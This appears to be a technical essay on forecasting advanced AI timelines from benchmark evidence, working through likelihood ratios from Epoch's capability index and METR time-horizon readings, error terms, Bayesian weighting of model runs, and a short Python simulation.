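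Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and its scores climb from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points. WeirdML, which tests machine learning skills, has a slope of 0.08, and the same climb takes about 35 points. At 14 points a year, the climb takes eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. A forecaster choosing an observation for next June would get a more decisive result from a benchmark like ARC-AGI, but only if its scores are rising steeply around June.

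Real scores don't always run from 0% to 100%. Guessing gets 25% on four-option questions, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect system below 100%. With a floor g and a ceiling c, the curve becomes:

expected score = g + (c − g) × σ(α × (C − D))

A score halfway between floor and ceiling now marks the point where capability equals difficulty. Leaving out the ceiling can be badly misleading once scores approach it. If scores stop at 92% because 8% of the answer key is wrong, a curve that runs to 100% implies that the remaining questions are extremely hard.

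The curve is also unreliable for new benchmarks, because hardly any system has done well on them yet and nearly all the data come from the flat part at the bottom. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. A forecaster who used those estimates would expect high scores too late, and would then mistake an ordinary result for evidence of shorter AI timelines.

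### Scatter around the curve

In Epoch AI's data, eight AI systems with an ECI between 138 and 139 scored between 36% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 73% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The standard deviation of their scores was 13 percentage points. The shaded 90% band on Epoch AI's chart of expected scores covers only uncertainty about the curve, so individual systems can fall well outside it. Using the band as the measurement error would make any likelihood ratio too extreme.

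The current version of the index estimates the scatter for each benchmark:

standard deviation = 2 × s × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and s is the standard deviation when μ is 50%. The standard deviation shrinks as μ approaches 0% or 100%, where scores have less room to vary. The scores follow a beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined between 0 and 1.

Suppose the best AI system today has an ECI of 162, and a made-up benchmark has a difficulty of 170, a slope of 0.1, a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%. Let s be 0.1 on a scale from the floor to the ceiling. The observation is a score of at least 70%.

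| Growth in effective compute | ECI | Expected score | Chance of at least 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 166 | 54% | 1% |
| 10-fold | 171 | 62% | 12% |
| 30-fold | 175 | 69% | 46% |
| 100-fold | 180 | 76% | 84% |

Without scatter, the chance would jump from zero to one at about 35-fold growth. With scatter, a run with tenfold growth can produce the observation, and a run with 100-fold growth can fail to. The table treats the conversion from effective compute to ECI as exact. Drawing k and the benchmark's difficulty from distributions would bring the four chances closer together, which would move the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

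### The Bayesian version of the index

Epoch AI changed its method for estimating the ECI on 4 November 2026. Until then, it found the set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores, and estimated the errors by refitting the model to resampled data. The new method gives each of these quantities a probability distribution. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents better-justified uncertainty estimates as the main benefit.

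Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that scores for systems stronger than GPT-4 shifted by only about one point on average. Readers can now also compare two systems by probability. GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

Epoch AI starts from a flat distribution for every system's capability and assumes nothing about how capability relates to release date or computation. The resulting distribution therefore reflects almost only the test scores, so a forecaster calculating likelihood ratios can use it directly as the measurement error in an observation model.

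That would not be safe with every index. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* (2026) fits a version with four skills and stabilizes its estimates by assuming that each new release in a series probably improves on the one before. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in the data, but anyone who used the scores as evidence of how fast AI is improving would be partly counting the assumption as an observation.

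### How well the predictions have done

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) tested how well training compute predicts benchmark scores. Owen used eleven language model designs, spanning five orders of magnitude in training compute, and predicted the scores of larger systems from those of smaller ones. When he extrapolated by one order of magnitude, his predictions for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, missed by 6 percentage points on average. For individual tasks, the average miss was 18 points. Averaging over many tasks cancels much of the error, so a broad index is a better observation to use than a single test.

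In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto added an intermediate step between training compute and benchmark scores. They found that a few underlying capabilities accounted for most of the variation in scores across about 100 public language models. Within a model family, those capabilities rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. The researchers could then use simpler tests to predict results on more complicated tasks, including GPT-4's performance as an agent.

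Later results are mixed. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) used a similar two-step method, predicting a general rating from release date and then scores on agent tasks from that rating. It forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was a little high. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed published data on how task scores change with scale and found a predictable pattern in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the pattern.

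Ho and colleagues' curves explain 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures overstate how well the method predicts, because the curves were fitted to the same scores. For a tougher test, Ho and colleagues used METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the systems and checked it on the rest, where the R² was 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data to test separately, the median R² was 0.62, and the predictions for SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average.

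### What breaks the link

The biggest forecasting failure so far came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, Epoch AI's trend line for the best ECI score would have reached about 138 in August 2025, but GPT-5 came out that month and scored 150. On ARC-AGI's curve, an ECI score of 138 corresponds to an expected score of 19%, and 150 corresponds to 72%. A forecaster could afterwards describe the 12-point gap as a roughly 20-fold gain in algorithms, but no one had included such a gain in the forecast.

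When Ho and colleagues extended their trend from September 2024, the forecast was only slightly too low. They had chosen that date as the least favourable because reasoning models arrived immediately afterwards.

Computation spent at answer time causes a related problem, because it can change a system's score while training compute stays the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on OTIS Mock AIME without extended thinking, 47% with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and 58% with 64,000. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems, it scored 3% with or without the extra thinking. So a forecaster can't correct for thinking time by adding a fixed number of points to every benchmark score. The forecaster has to specify the budget in the observation, or at least make clear that any budget counts.

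Saturation makes scores less informative even if the curve is right. *A benchmark is a sensor* converts scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath back into ECI. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The error grows this much if scores are equally noisy everywhere on the curve, because the curve is about five times flatter at 95%. Under Epoch AI's formula, in which noise shrinks near the top of the curve, the error would only grow to about 1.7. The better assumption depends on the benchmark, and a few wrong answers in its answer key would make the wider error more realistic.

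Developers can also train systems to do well on a particular benchmark. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. In its data on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the tiny Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B (ECI 85) scored 35%, while LLaMA-7B (ECI 96) scored 11%. We can't tell from the data whether Alibaba trained Qwen for this benchmark or just trained it on a lot of mathematics. The difference matters little for the observation model, because the score overstates general capability in both cases.

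Developers also specialise more broadly. Claude models tend to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fall short of them on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tend to do the opposite. If the observation is "any system passes 80%", the developer that specialises in that skill will probably be the first to pass 80%, and will do so earlier than the general frontier would suggest.

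The four-skill index was built to deal with this, and it predicts left-out scores much better than a single number does. But only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark in its data have a score, and four of its ten fits placed the human baselines differently. The data also include people, whose strengths differ sharply from those of AI systems, so the index's advantage may be smaller for AI systems alone. A forecaster who cares about one skill might do better to extrapolate scores directly on a benchmark that tests it, which Ho and colleagues also suggest when a single capability number fits badly.

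Besides predicting scores from training compute, a timeline model may need to predict useful work from scores, and high scores don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six AI systems, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### A likelihood ratio from the ECI

A forecaster can use the index itself as the observation, which removes the need for a curve for any single benchmark. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the best score rose 7.4 points in 180 days, from 155.1 on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, to 162.5 on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

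Suppose the underlying trend is either fast growth, where the frontier rises by 14 points a year, or slow growth, where it returns to the rate of 6 points a year seen before reasoning models. Over the 180 days, the frontier would rise by 6.9 points under fast growth and 3.0 points under slow growth.

The 90% intervals for the two scores run from 153.0 to 157.2 and from 159.3 to 165.8. Dividing each width by 3.29 gives standard deviations of about 1.3 and 2.0 points. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √(1.3² + 2.0²), or about 2.3 (using the unrounded figures). With normally distributed errors, the ratio is:

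P(rise | fast) / P(rise | slow) = e^(−(7.4 − 6.9)² / (2 × 2.3²)) / e^(−(7.4 − 3.0)² / (2 × 2.3²)) ≈ 6

Epoch AI estimated the fast-growth rate of 14 points a year from data that include these two scores, which would normally bias the test toward fast growth. This matters little here, because the record scores up to December 2025 already imply nearly 15 points a year, and using 15 instead of 14 hardly changes the result.

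A ratio of 6 between growth rates is not a ratio of 6 between arrival dates. Some early-arrival runs have slow growth and a low threshold for advanced AI, and many late-arrival runs have fast growth and a high one. Suppose 80% of early runs and 50% of late runs have fast growth. Since only relative sizes matter, let the observation have probability 6 under fast growth and 1 under slow growth:

likelihood ratio = (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1) = 5.0 / 3.5 ≈ 1.4

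That raises the probability of early arrival from 50% to 59%. Better measurement of growth could not raise it much further. Even certainty that growth was fast would give a ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, the highest that evidence about growth can produce. Certainty that growth was slow would give 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, a larger shift in the other direction.

The combined error of 2.3 is the least reliable number in the calculation, because it is only correct if the errors in the two scores are independent. They are probably positively correlated, since Epoch AI fits all the scores together. If it has misjudged the difficulty of a benchmark used to test both systems, both scores move in the same direction and the error partly cancels in the difference. The fixed points at 130 and 150 have a similar effect, since any error in the scale above 150 stretches both scores. The published intervals don't show how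 strong the correlation is.

The table shows how much this and two other choices matter.

| Change | Fast against slow growth | Early against late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1.4 |
| Errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 27 | 1.6 |
| Slow growth means 8.4 points a year | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Record scores also scatter around the trend | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The 8.4 figure comes from Ho and colleagues' estimate for the period before April 2024, converted to ECI points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in progress to the same month, several months before the first reasoning model. Releases vary in timing and size, which leaves record scores about 1.2 points away from the trend line, and the last row allows for this. Some of that distance is measurement error, so the row counts a little of that error twice.

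The new Bayesian method gets around the correlation problem by producing thousands of joint draws, each with a value for every AI system. Subtracting one system's value from the other's in each draw gives a distribution for the difference that accounts for the shared errors. Both scores have to come from the same fit, because Epoch AI's estimates shift as new data arrive, even for systems with no new results. For example, DeepSeek-R1 has an ECI of 138.0 in an early data set and 139.7 in the one from September 2026. An observation such as "the ECI passes 180 by next June" should therefore include the version of the index that will settle it.

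Comparing only two growth rates can also mislead. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November 2026, which implies growth of about 27 points a year since Fable 5. The score was at the very top of the 90% interval that Epoch AI's September trend gave for that week, roughly 164 to 174. With the same combined error of 2.3, this rise would be about 90 times as likely under growth of 14 points a year as under 6, but about 20 times as likely under 28 as under 14. A forecaster who considered only 6 and 14 would become almost certain of 14, even though that rate fits the rise poorly. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point, and it mixes scores from the old and new methods.

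Ho and colleagues had already tested how well their framework detects such an acceleration. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. Even if it detected every real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.38, or 2.6, for acceleration over steady growth. The ratio for early over late arrival would be lower still.

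## Computing the ratio: a worked example

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its record of time horizons, the task lengths at which AI systems succeed half the time. METR estimated the horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Anthropic had announced the system on 7 April, about 4.4 months after releasing Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about 5 hours. A task-horizon model with only two uncertain parameters can turn these figures into a likelihood ratio between early and late arrival of advanced AI.

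The 5 hours is a round figure. *The Autonomous Frontier* gives METR's first measurement of Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes. The revised task suite raised it to 5 hours 20 minutes, and METR's March 2026 correction then lowered recent horizons somewhat.

### The model

Time horizons double every d months, and advanced AI arrives after N more doublings, counted from the release of Opus 4.5:

arrival = d × N months

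The doubling time d has a median of 5 months, and N has a median of 9 doublings. Both are lognormal, and the natural logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 0.35, so about two-thirds of the draws fall within a factor of e^0.35, or 1.42, of the median. For d, that range is 3.5 to 7.1 months, which covers most of the doubling times that METR has measured. For N, it is 6.3 to 12.8 doublings. Nine doublings from 5 hours give 2,560 hours, or about 1.3 work years. d and N are independent, and d stays constant within a run.

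The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the arrival time is lognormal too. Its median is 5 × 9 = 45 months, which falls in August 2029, and its log spread is √(0.35² + 0.35²) = 0.49. About two-thirds of runs therefore have an arrival time between 27 and 74 months. An arrival before 45 months counts as early, so half of the runs are early and half are late.

### The probability in a single run

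It is easiest to work in doublings. Going from 5 hours to 16 takes log₂(16/5) = 1.68 doublings. In a run with doubling time d, the true horizon grows by 4.4/d doublings over the 4.4 months, and the measured growth is the true growth plus an error:

measured growth = 4.4/d + error

The error follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings. A run therefore gives the observation, a measured horizon of at least 16 hours, this probability:

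P(at least 16 hours | d) = Φ((4.4/d − 1.68) / 0.7)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table works through five possible runs.

| d (months) | N | Arrival (months) | Group | True horizon after 4.4 months | Chance of measuring at least 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 27 | Early | 13.8 hours | 38% |
| 3 | 18 | 54 | Late | 13.8 hours | 38% |
| 5 | 7 | 35 | Early | 9.2 hours | 13% |
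| 7 | 6 | 42 | Early | 7.7 hours | 7% |
| 7 | 10 | 70 | Late | 7.7 hours | 7% |

N doesn't affect the last column, because the number of doublings still to come doesn't change how fast horizons grow now. The observation can distinguish early runs from late ones only because early runs tend to have a shorter d.

How strong is that tendency? A run with doubling time d is early if N is below 45/d, and the probability of that is

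P(early | d) = Φ(ln(5/d) / 0.35)

This gives 93% for a doubling time of 3 months, 50% for 5 months and 17% for 7 months.

### Averaging over the two groups

The last step is to average the chance of the observation over the early runs, and then over the late ones. The following Python program does this with a million runs.

```python
import math, random

months, error = 4.4, 0.7
needed = math.log2(16 / 5)              # 1.68 doublings
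total = {"early": 0, "late": 0}
count = {"early": 0, "late": 0}

for run in range(1_000_000):
    d = random.lognormvariate(math.log(5), 0.35)
    N = random.lognormvariate(math.log(9), 0.35)
    group = "early" if d * N < 45 else "late"
    z = (months / d - needed) / error
    total[group] += 0.5 * (1 + math.erf(z / math.sqrt(2)))
    count[group] += 1

early = total["early"] / count["early"]
late = total["late"] / count["late"]
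print(early, late, early / late)        # about 0.23, 0.10 and 2.2
```

The line with `math.erf` calculates Φ(z). The average is 23.2% for early runs and 10.4% for late ones, so the likelihood ratio is 2.2. Even odds of arrival before August 2029 become 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%. A starting probability of 20% becomes 36%.

If the measured horizon had come out below 16 hours, the ratio would have been 76.8/89.6, or 0.86. That would lower a 50% probability to 46%, a much smaller change, because a reading below 16 hours was likely under the model in both groups.

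The ratio is only 2.2, even though the measured horizon more than tripled in 4.4 months, because the early and late runs predict similar growth over that period and the measurement error is large. The median doubling time is 4.1 months among the early runs and 6.1 months among the late ones. Over 4.4 months, a 5-hour horizon would grow to 10.5 hours at the early runs' rate and 8.3 hours at the late runs' rate, a difference of a third of a doubling. The measurement error is twice that. The true horizon reaches 16 hours in only 3% of all runs, while the measured horizon does so in 17%. In about seven-eighths of the runs that match the observation, the measured horizon reached 16 hours only because of measurement error.

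The program adds up probabilities instead of drawing a random error for each run and counting hits. Both methods give the same answer on average, but with 10,000 runs the ratio is typically off by about 0.03 when we add up probabilities and by about 0.11 when we count hits.

The starting horizon has a modest effect on the ratio. If it is 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 5 hours, the growth needed falls to 1.58 doublings, the probabilities rise to 27% and 13%, and the ratio is 2.1.

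### "At least 16 hours" and "exactly 16 hours"

Suppose a forecaster reads METR's result as a measurement of exactly 16 hours. The likelihood ratio then falls to about 1.6.

The probability of measuring any exact value is zero, so the calculation uses a narrow window around the value. Measured growth between 1.63 and 1.73 doublings corresponds to a reading between 15.5 and 16.6 hours. This happens in 3.9% of early runs and 2.4% of late ones, a ratio of about 1.6. As the window narrows, the ratio approaches 1.59. Replacing the expression for Φ(z) in the program with `math.exp(-z * z / 2)`, the relative height of the bell curve, gives this limit directly. The two averages are then no longer probabilities, but their ratio is correct.

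The ratio drops because "at least 16 hours" also covers readings of 20, 30 or 60 hours, and those favour early arrival more strongly:

| Exact reading | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.8 |
| 16 hours | 1.6 |
| 32 hours | 3.8 |

The ratio for "at least 16 hours" is an average of the ratios for every reading from 16 hours up, weighted by how often late runs produce each of them. It has to be higher than the ratio at the bottom of that range. (A reading of exactly 8 hours counts slightly against early arrival, even though the horizon would have grown by 60% in 4.4 months.)

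The right ratio depends on what METR learned. Its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the result means "at least 16 hours" and the ratio is 2.2. If METR had reliably measured a horizon of 16 hours, the ratio would be 1.6, because "at least 16" would discard the information that the horizon wasn't 30. The same applies to a forecaster who registered "at least 16 hours by May" in advance. They should use 2.2 while they know only that the answer was yes, and switch to the ratio for the measured horizon once they see a reliable number.

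The midpoint of METR's interval provides a rough check. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of 8.5 to 55 hours is √(8.5 × 55), or 21.6 hours. Treating the result as exactly 21.6 hours gives a ratio of 2.2, the same as treating it as "at least 16". Such a close match is luck, but it is reassuring that two defensible readings of the result don't conflict.

### Where the 0.7 comes from

The error of 0.7 doublings comes from the same interval, 8.5 to 55 hours, which spans log₂(55/8.5) = 2.69 doublings. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations of a normal distribution, so the standard deviation is 2.69/3.92 = 0.69 doublings.

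That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR examined the main sources of uncertainty in its horizon estimates, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. The last column converts each effect into doublings.

| Source | Effect on the 50% horizon | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two either way | ±1.0 |
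| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower for recent systems | Up to −0.6 |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, within 5% to 10% for most others | −0.7 for Opus 4.6 |
| Noise in task lengths | About 30% lower for the leading systems, possibly 0% to 60% | −0.5 (0 to −1.3) |

The published intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. METR resamples its tasks, refits the curve each time and measures how much the horizon changes. The factor of two is a 95% range, so the standard deviation is about 0.5 doublings. METR considers this the largest source of uncertainty, because about 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, and the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length strongly affect the estimate.

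Four tasks moved the horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 by as much as the whole error term in this example. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer may have trained on it. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from four public tasks in AI research and development, on which Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine, because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems of that kind.

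When a logistic curve is used, failures on easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the curve gives such failures a probability near zero. Fitting them makes the curve shallower, which moves the point where it crosses 50% toward longer tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

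Giving every system the same slope avoids much of this. METR found that a shared slope predicted results on held-out tasks better than the alternatives it tried. With that slope, Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of a little over 8 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian started from the shared slope and found that more flexible curves made almost no difference for the strongest systems. So for those systems, most of the uncertainty about the curve seems to be about its slope.

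Noise in task lengths is the hardest to quantify. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizon of any system that can do them. To get the 30% reduction, METR added extra noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

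### What belongs in the error term

These effects can't be added to the 0.69, because the model predicts growth between two systems and the measurements of both have errors. The interval for Opus 4.5 on the revised suite runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which implies a standard deviation of 0.54 doublings. If the two errors were independent, the error in the growth would be √(0.69² + 0.54²) = 0.87, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.8.

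But METR tested both systems on largely the same tasks. If those tasks happen to suit AI, both horizons come out too long and part of the error cancels. With a correlation of 0.5, the error in the growth is 0.63 and the ratio is 2.6. An error of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of a little under 0.4. METR resamples separately for each system, so the correlation can't be calculated from its intervals. But its raw data are public, so anyone could repeatedly resample the tasks, refit both systems on each sample and measure how much the difference between them varies.

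Errors that affect every system equally do not change the measured growth between systems. For example, the systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings), would shift the readings for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview by the same amount. It would, however, change the number of doublings still needed, since the target is a true task length. Ordinary uncertainty about the human times matters less. ErnestScribbler found that it widens the intervals by 14%, which would raise 0.69 to 0.78.

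A bias that grows towards the top of the task suite doesn't cancel out when horizons are compared. The effects in the table of METR's findings are mostly negative, and they are largest for the most capable systems. According to METR, noise in task lengths made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. The calculation should therefore shift the centre of the error as well as widen it. If correcting the bias would lower Mythos Preview's horizon by 30% relative to that of Opus 4.5, measured growth is 0.51 doublings too high on average. The observation then becomes more likely in every run. Its probability rises to 47% in early runs and 29% in late ones, and the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.6.

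This bias is probably the most serious weakness in the headline figure. A forecaster who accepts METR's March findings should expect some inflation at 16 hours and treat 2.2 as a high estimate.

### Halving and doubling the error

| Error (doublings) | Early runs | Late runs | Ratio for at least 16 hours | Ratio for exactly 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 0.1% | 60 | 30 |
| 0.35 | 12% | 1.5% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
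| 0.7 | 23% | 10% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 35% | 26% | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Doubling the error removes most of the evidence. A quarter of the late runs would then produce a reading of at least 16 hours, mostly by chance, and even odds would move only to 58%. Halving the error has a much larger effect and would move even odds to 89%, because a slow run can no longer reach 16 hours by chance.

With no error, the observation requires a doubling time of 2.6 months or less. A run that fast is late only if it needs more than 17 doublings, and few runs draw an N that large. The resulting ratio of 60 is arithmetically correct but fragile, because only about five in 10,000 runs would be late and match the observation. That number depends on the extreme tails of two distributions, which nobody has good grounds for specifying so precisely. The ratio of 8.2 has the same problem to a lesser degree.

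Forecasters can't get the smaller error by using METR's 80% horizon as a second measurement. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) explains that METR's curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom aren't fitted separately. Better performance on very hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the error for Opus 4.5 fell from 0.9 doublings to 0.54. By February 2026, the added tasks were helping less at the top of the range. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few consistent failures, the data do little to limit how far right the fitted curve can extend.

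In nearly two-thirds of the runs, the true horizon after 4.4 months is below 10 hours, where METR's suite still has plenty of tasks that a system would fail. The error in those runs should be smaller than for a system that has nearly exhausted the suite. If every run had Opus 4.5's error of 0.54, the probabilities would be 19% and 6%, and the ratio would be a little over 3. A more careful observation model would let the error grow with the true horizon in each run, which takes one extra line in the program and a guess about how quickly the error grows.

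## Updating the whole model on a record of progress

Forecasters have more than one measurement to learn from. METR has published dozens of time horizons, and there are also benchmark scores, company revenues and surveys of engineers. To use them together, a forecaster gives each run of the timeline model a weight equal to its likelihood, the probability of all the data if that run were the real history. Dividing each likelihood by the total makes the weights add up to 1:

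weight of run i = L_i / (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_n)

The updated probability that advanced AI arrives by a given date is the sum of the weights of the runs in which it has arrived by then. Calculating this for every date gives the full distribution of arrival dates, so nobody has to choose a cut-off date in advance.

### Six runs by hand

The model with a doubling time of d months and N remaining doublings is small enough to update on paper. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours in November 2025. The record consists of two later readings, 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a 40-hour work week in November 2026. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies an error of 0.9 doublings. The November reading comes from a new set of tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so the example assumes an error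 of one doubling.

| Run | d | N | Arrival (months) | Horizon in February | Horizon in November | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 24 | 8.9 hours | 80 hours | 0.54 | 17% |
| B | 3.5 | 14 | 49 | 8.2 hours | 54 hours | 0.76 | 23% |
| C | 4 | 10 | 40 | 7.7 hours | 40 hours | 0.78 | 24% |
| D | 5 | 8 | 40 | 7.1 hours | 26 hours | 0.58 | 18% |
| E | 6 | 9 | 54 | 6.7 hours | 20 hours | 0.39 | 12% |
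| F | 8 | 10 | 80 | 6.2 hours | 14 hours | 0.19 | 6% |

Each likelihood is the product of two bell-curve heights, e^(−z²/2), where z is the miss divided by the error. In run A, the horizon grows by 0.83 doublings by February, while the measured growth is 1.26. The miss is 0.43 doublings, so z is 0.48 and the height is 0.89. By November, the horizon in the run has grown by 4 doublings and the measured horizon by 3, which gives a height of 0.61. Run A's likelihood is therefore 0.89 × 0.61 = 0.54.

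In runs A, C and D, arrival comes within 45 months. Their combined probability rises from 50% to 59%, so the two readings together have a likelihood ratio of 1.4 for arrival by then. But run A, the earliest, stays at 17% because its growth was faster than the November reading showed, so the record doesn't change the probability of arrival within 30 months.

More data should narrow the arrival distribution on average, though a particular year's data can widen it. The AI Futures Project explained why in reply to a reader's question about its model. If the data suggest later arrival, the runs that fit them are ones in which computation and staff grow slowly, and slow growth spreads the possible dates over more years.

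### How many runs still count

After weighting, a few runs may carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Here the w's are the weights divided by their total. If all n weights are equal, the formula gives n, and if one run has all the weight, it gives 1. The six runs in the table have an effective sample size of 5.2, so the data hardly distinguish between them.

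Suppose that 50 out of 10,000 runs fit the data well, with a likelihood of 1, and the other 9,950 have a likelihood of 0.001. The effective sample size is 72. If these runs give a 50% chance of early arrival, another 10,000 runs could easily give 44% or 56%.

The effective sample size can be high even when the model fits poorly. If every run misses the data equally badly, the weights are equal and the formula gives the full 10,000. The forecaster should also check the average likelihood across runs, before normalizing the weights, and compare it with the value the model typically gives for data it generated itself.

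### Discarding runs or searching for better ones

Weighting needs a formula for the likelihood, and some simulations are too complicated to have one. For these, approximate Bayesian computation keeps the runs whose output falls within a chosen tolerance of the observation, discards the rest, and counts the kept runs equally.

The result depends heavily on the tolerance when few runs survive. If we keep the runs in the table whose November horizon is within a factor of 1.5 of 40 hours, only B and C remain, and the chance of early arrival is 50%. If we raise the factor to 1.6, we also keep D, and the chance is 67%. Tightening the tolerance removes runs that fit poorly but can leave too few. One solution is to make a very large number of runs, add random measurement error to each run's output before comparing it with the data, and tighten the tolerance until the answer stops changing.

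Running the model more times stops working once the record is long. If 4% of runs match one observation, a million runs leave 40,000. With three unrelated observations that each match 4% of runs, a million runs leave 64.

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the waste by searching for parameter values that fit. It starts from one set of values and repeatedly proposes a small change. If the new values have a larger product of prior probability and likelihood, the chain moves to them. If the product is smaller, the chain moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one. Starting from run D, for instance, shortening the doubling time from 5 months to 4 raises the likelihood from 0.58 to 0.78. If both values had the same prior probability, the chain would always accept this move and would accept the reverse move about 75% of the time. Over many steps, the chain visits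 each region of parameter values in proportion to that region's updated probability.

The method requires a likelihood. Each step also depends on the one before, so 10,000 steps carry less information than 10,000 independent draws. For a model with two parameters and a handful of data points, weighting is simpler and works well. A model with dozens of uncertain parameters and several years of data probably requires the chain.

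### Scores that share their errors

Multiplying the two likelihoods in the table is correct only if the errors in the two readings are independent. They are not, because both readings measure growth from the same 5-hour score. If METR underestimated Opus 4.5's horizon, growth looks too fast in both the February and November readings.

Two readings from METR's old task suite show how much this can matter. The example compares fast growth, with a doubling every 4 months, against slow growth, with a doubling every 6. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours 2.5 months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 21.6 hours, the midpoint of its interval, 4.4 months after Opus 4.5. If every system's score has an independent error of 0.5 doublings, each growth figure has an error of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7 doublings. The correlation between the two errors is 0.5, because half of the variance in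 each comes from Opus 4.5.

| Evidence | Ratio for fast against slow growth |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 alone | 1.4 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 2.4 |
| Both, multiplied as if independent | 3.4 |
| Both, with the shared error | 2.5 |

Once we know Mythos Preview's score, the score for Opus 4.6 adds almost no information. The real correlation is probably higher, since both systems took largely the same tasks, including the few very long ones. Cotra notes that METR has more often guessed how long those tasks take humans.

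To handle shared errors in a simulation, the forecaster draws them once per run or uses a likelihood that includes the correlations. In the table of six runs, an error of 0.5 doublings in the starting score lowers the chance of early arrival from 59% to 57%.

### An allowance for a wrong model

Even with perfect measurements, a simple growth curve would miss reality. Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (2001), a standard work on fitting simulations to data, therefore adds a term for the model's own error:

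observation = model prediction + model error + measurement error

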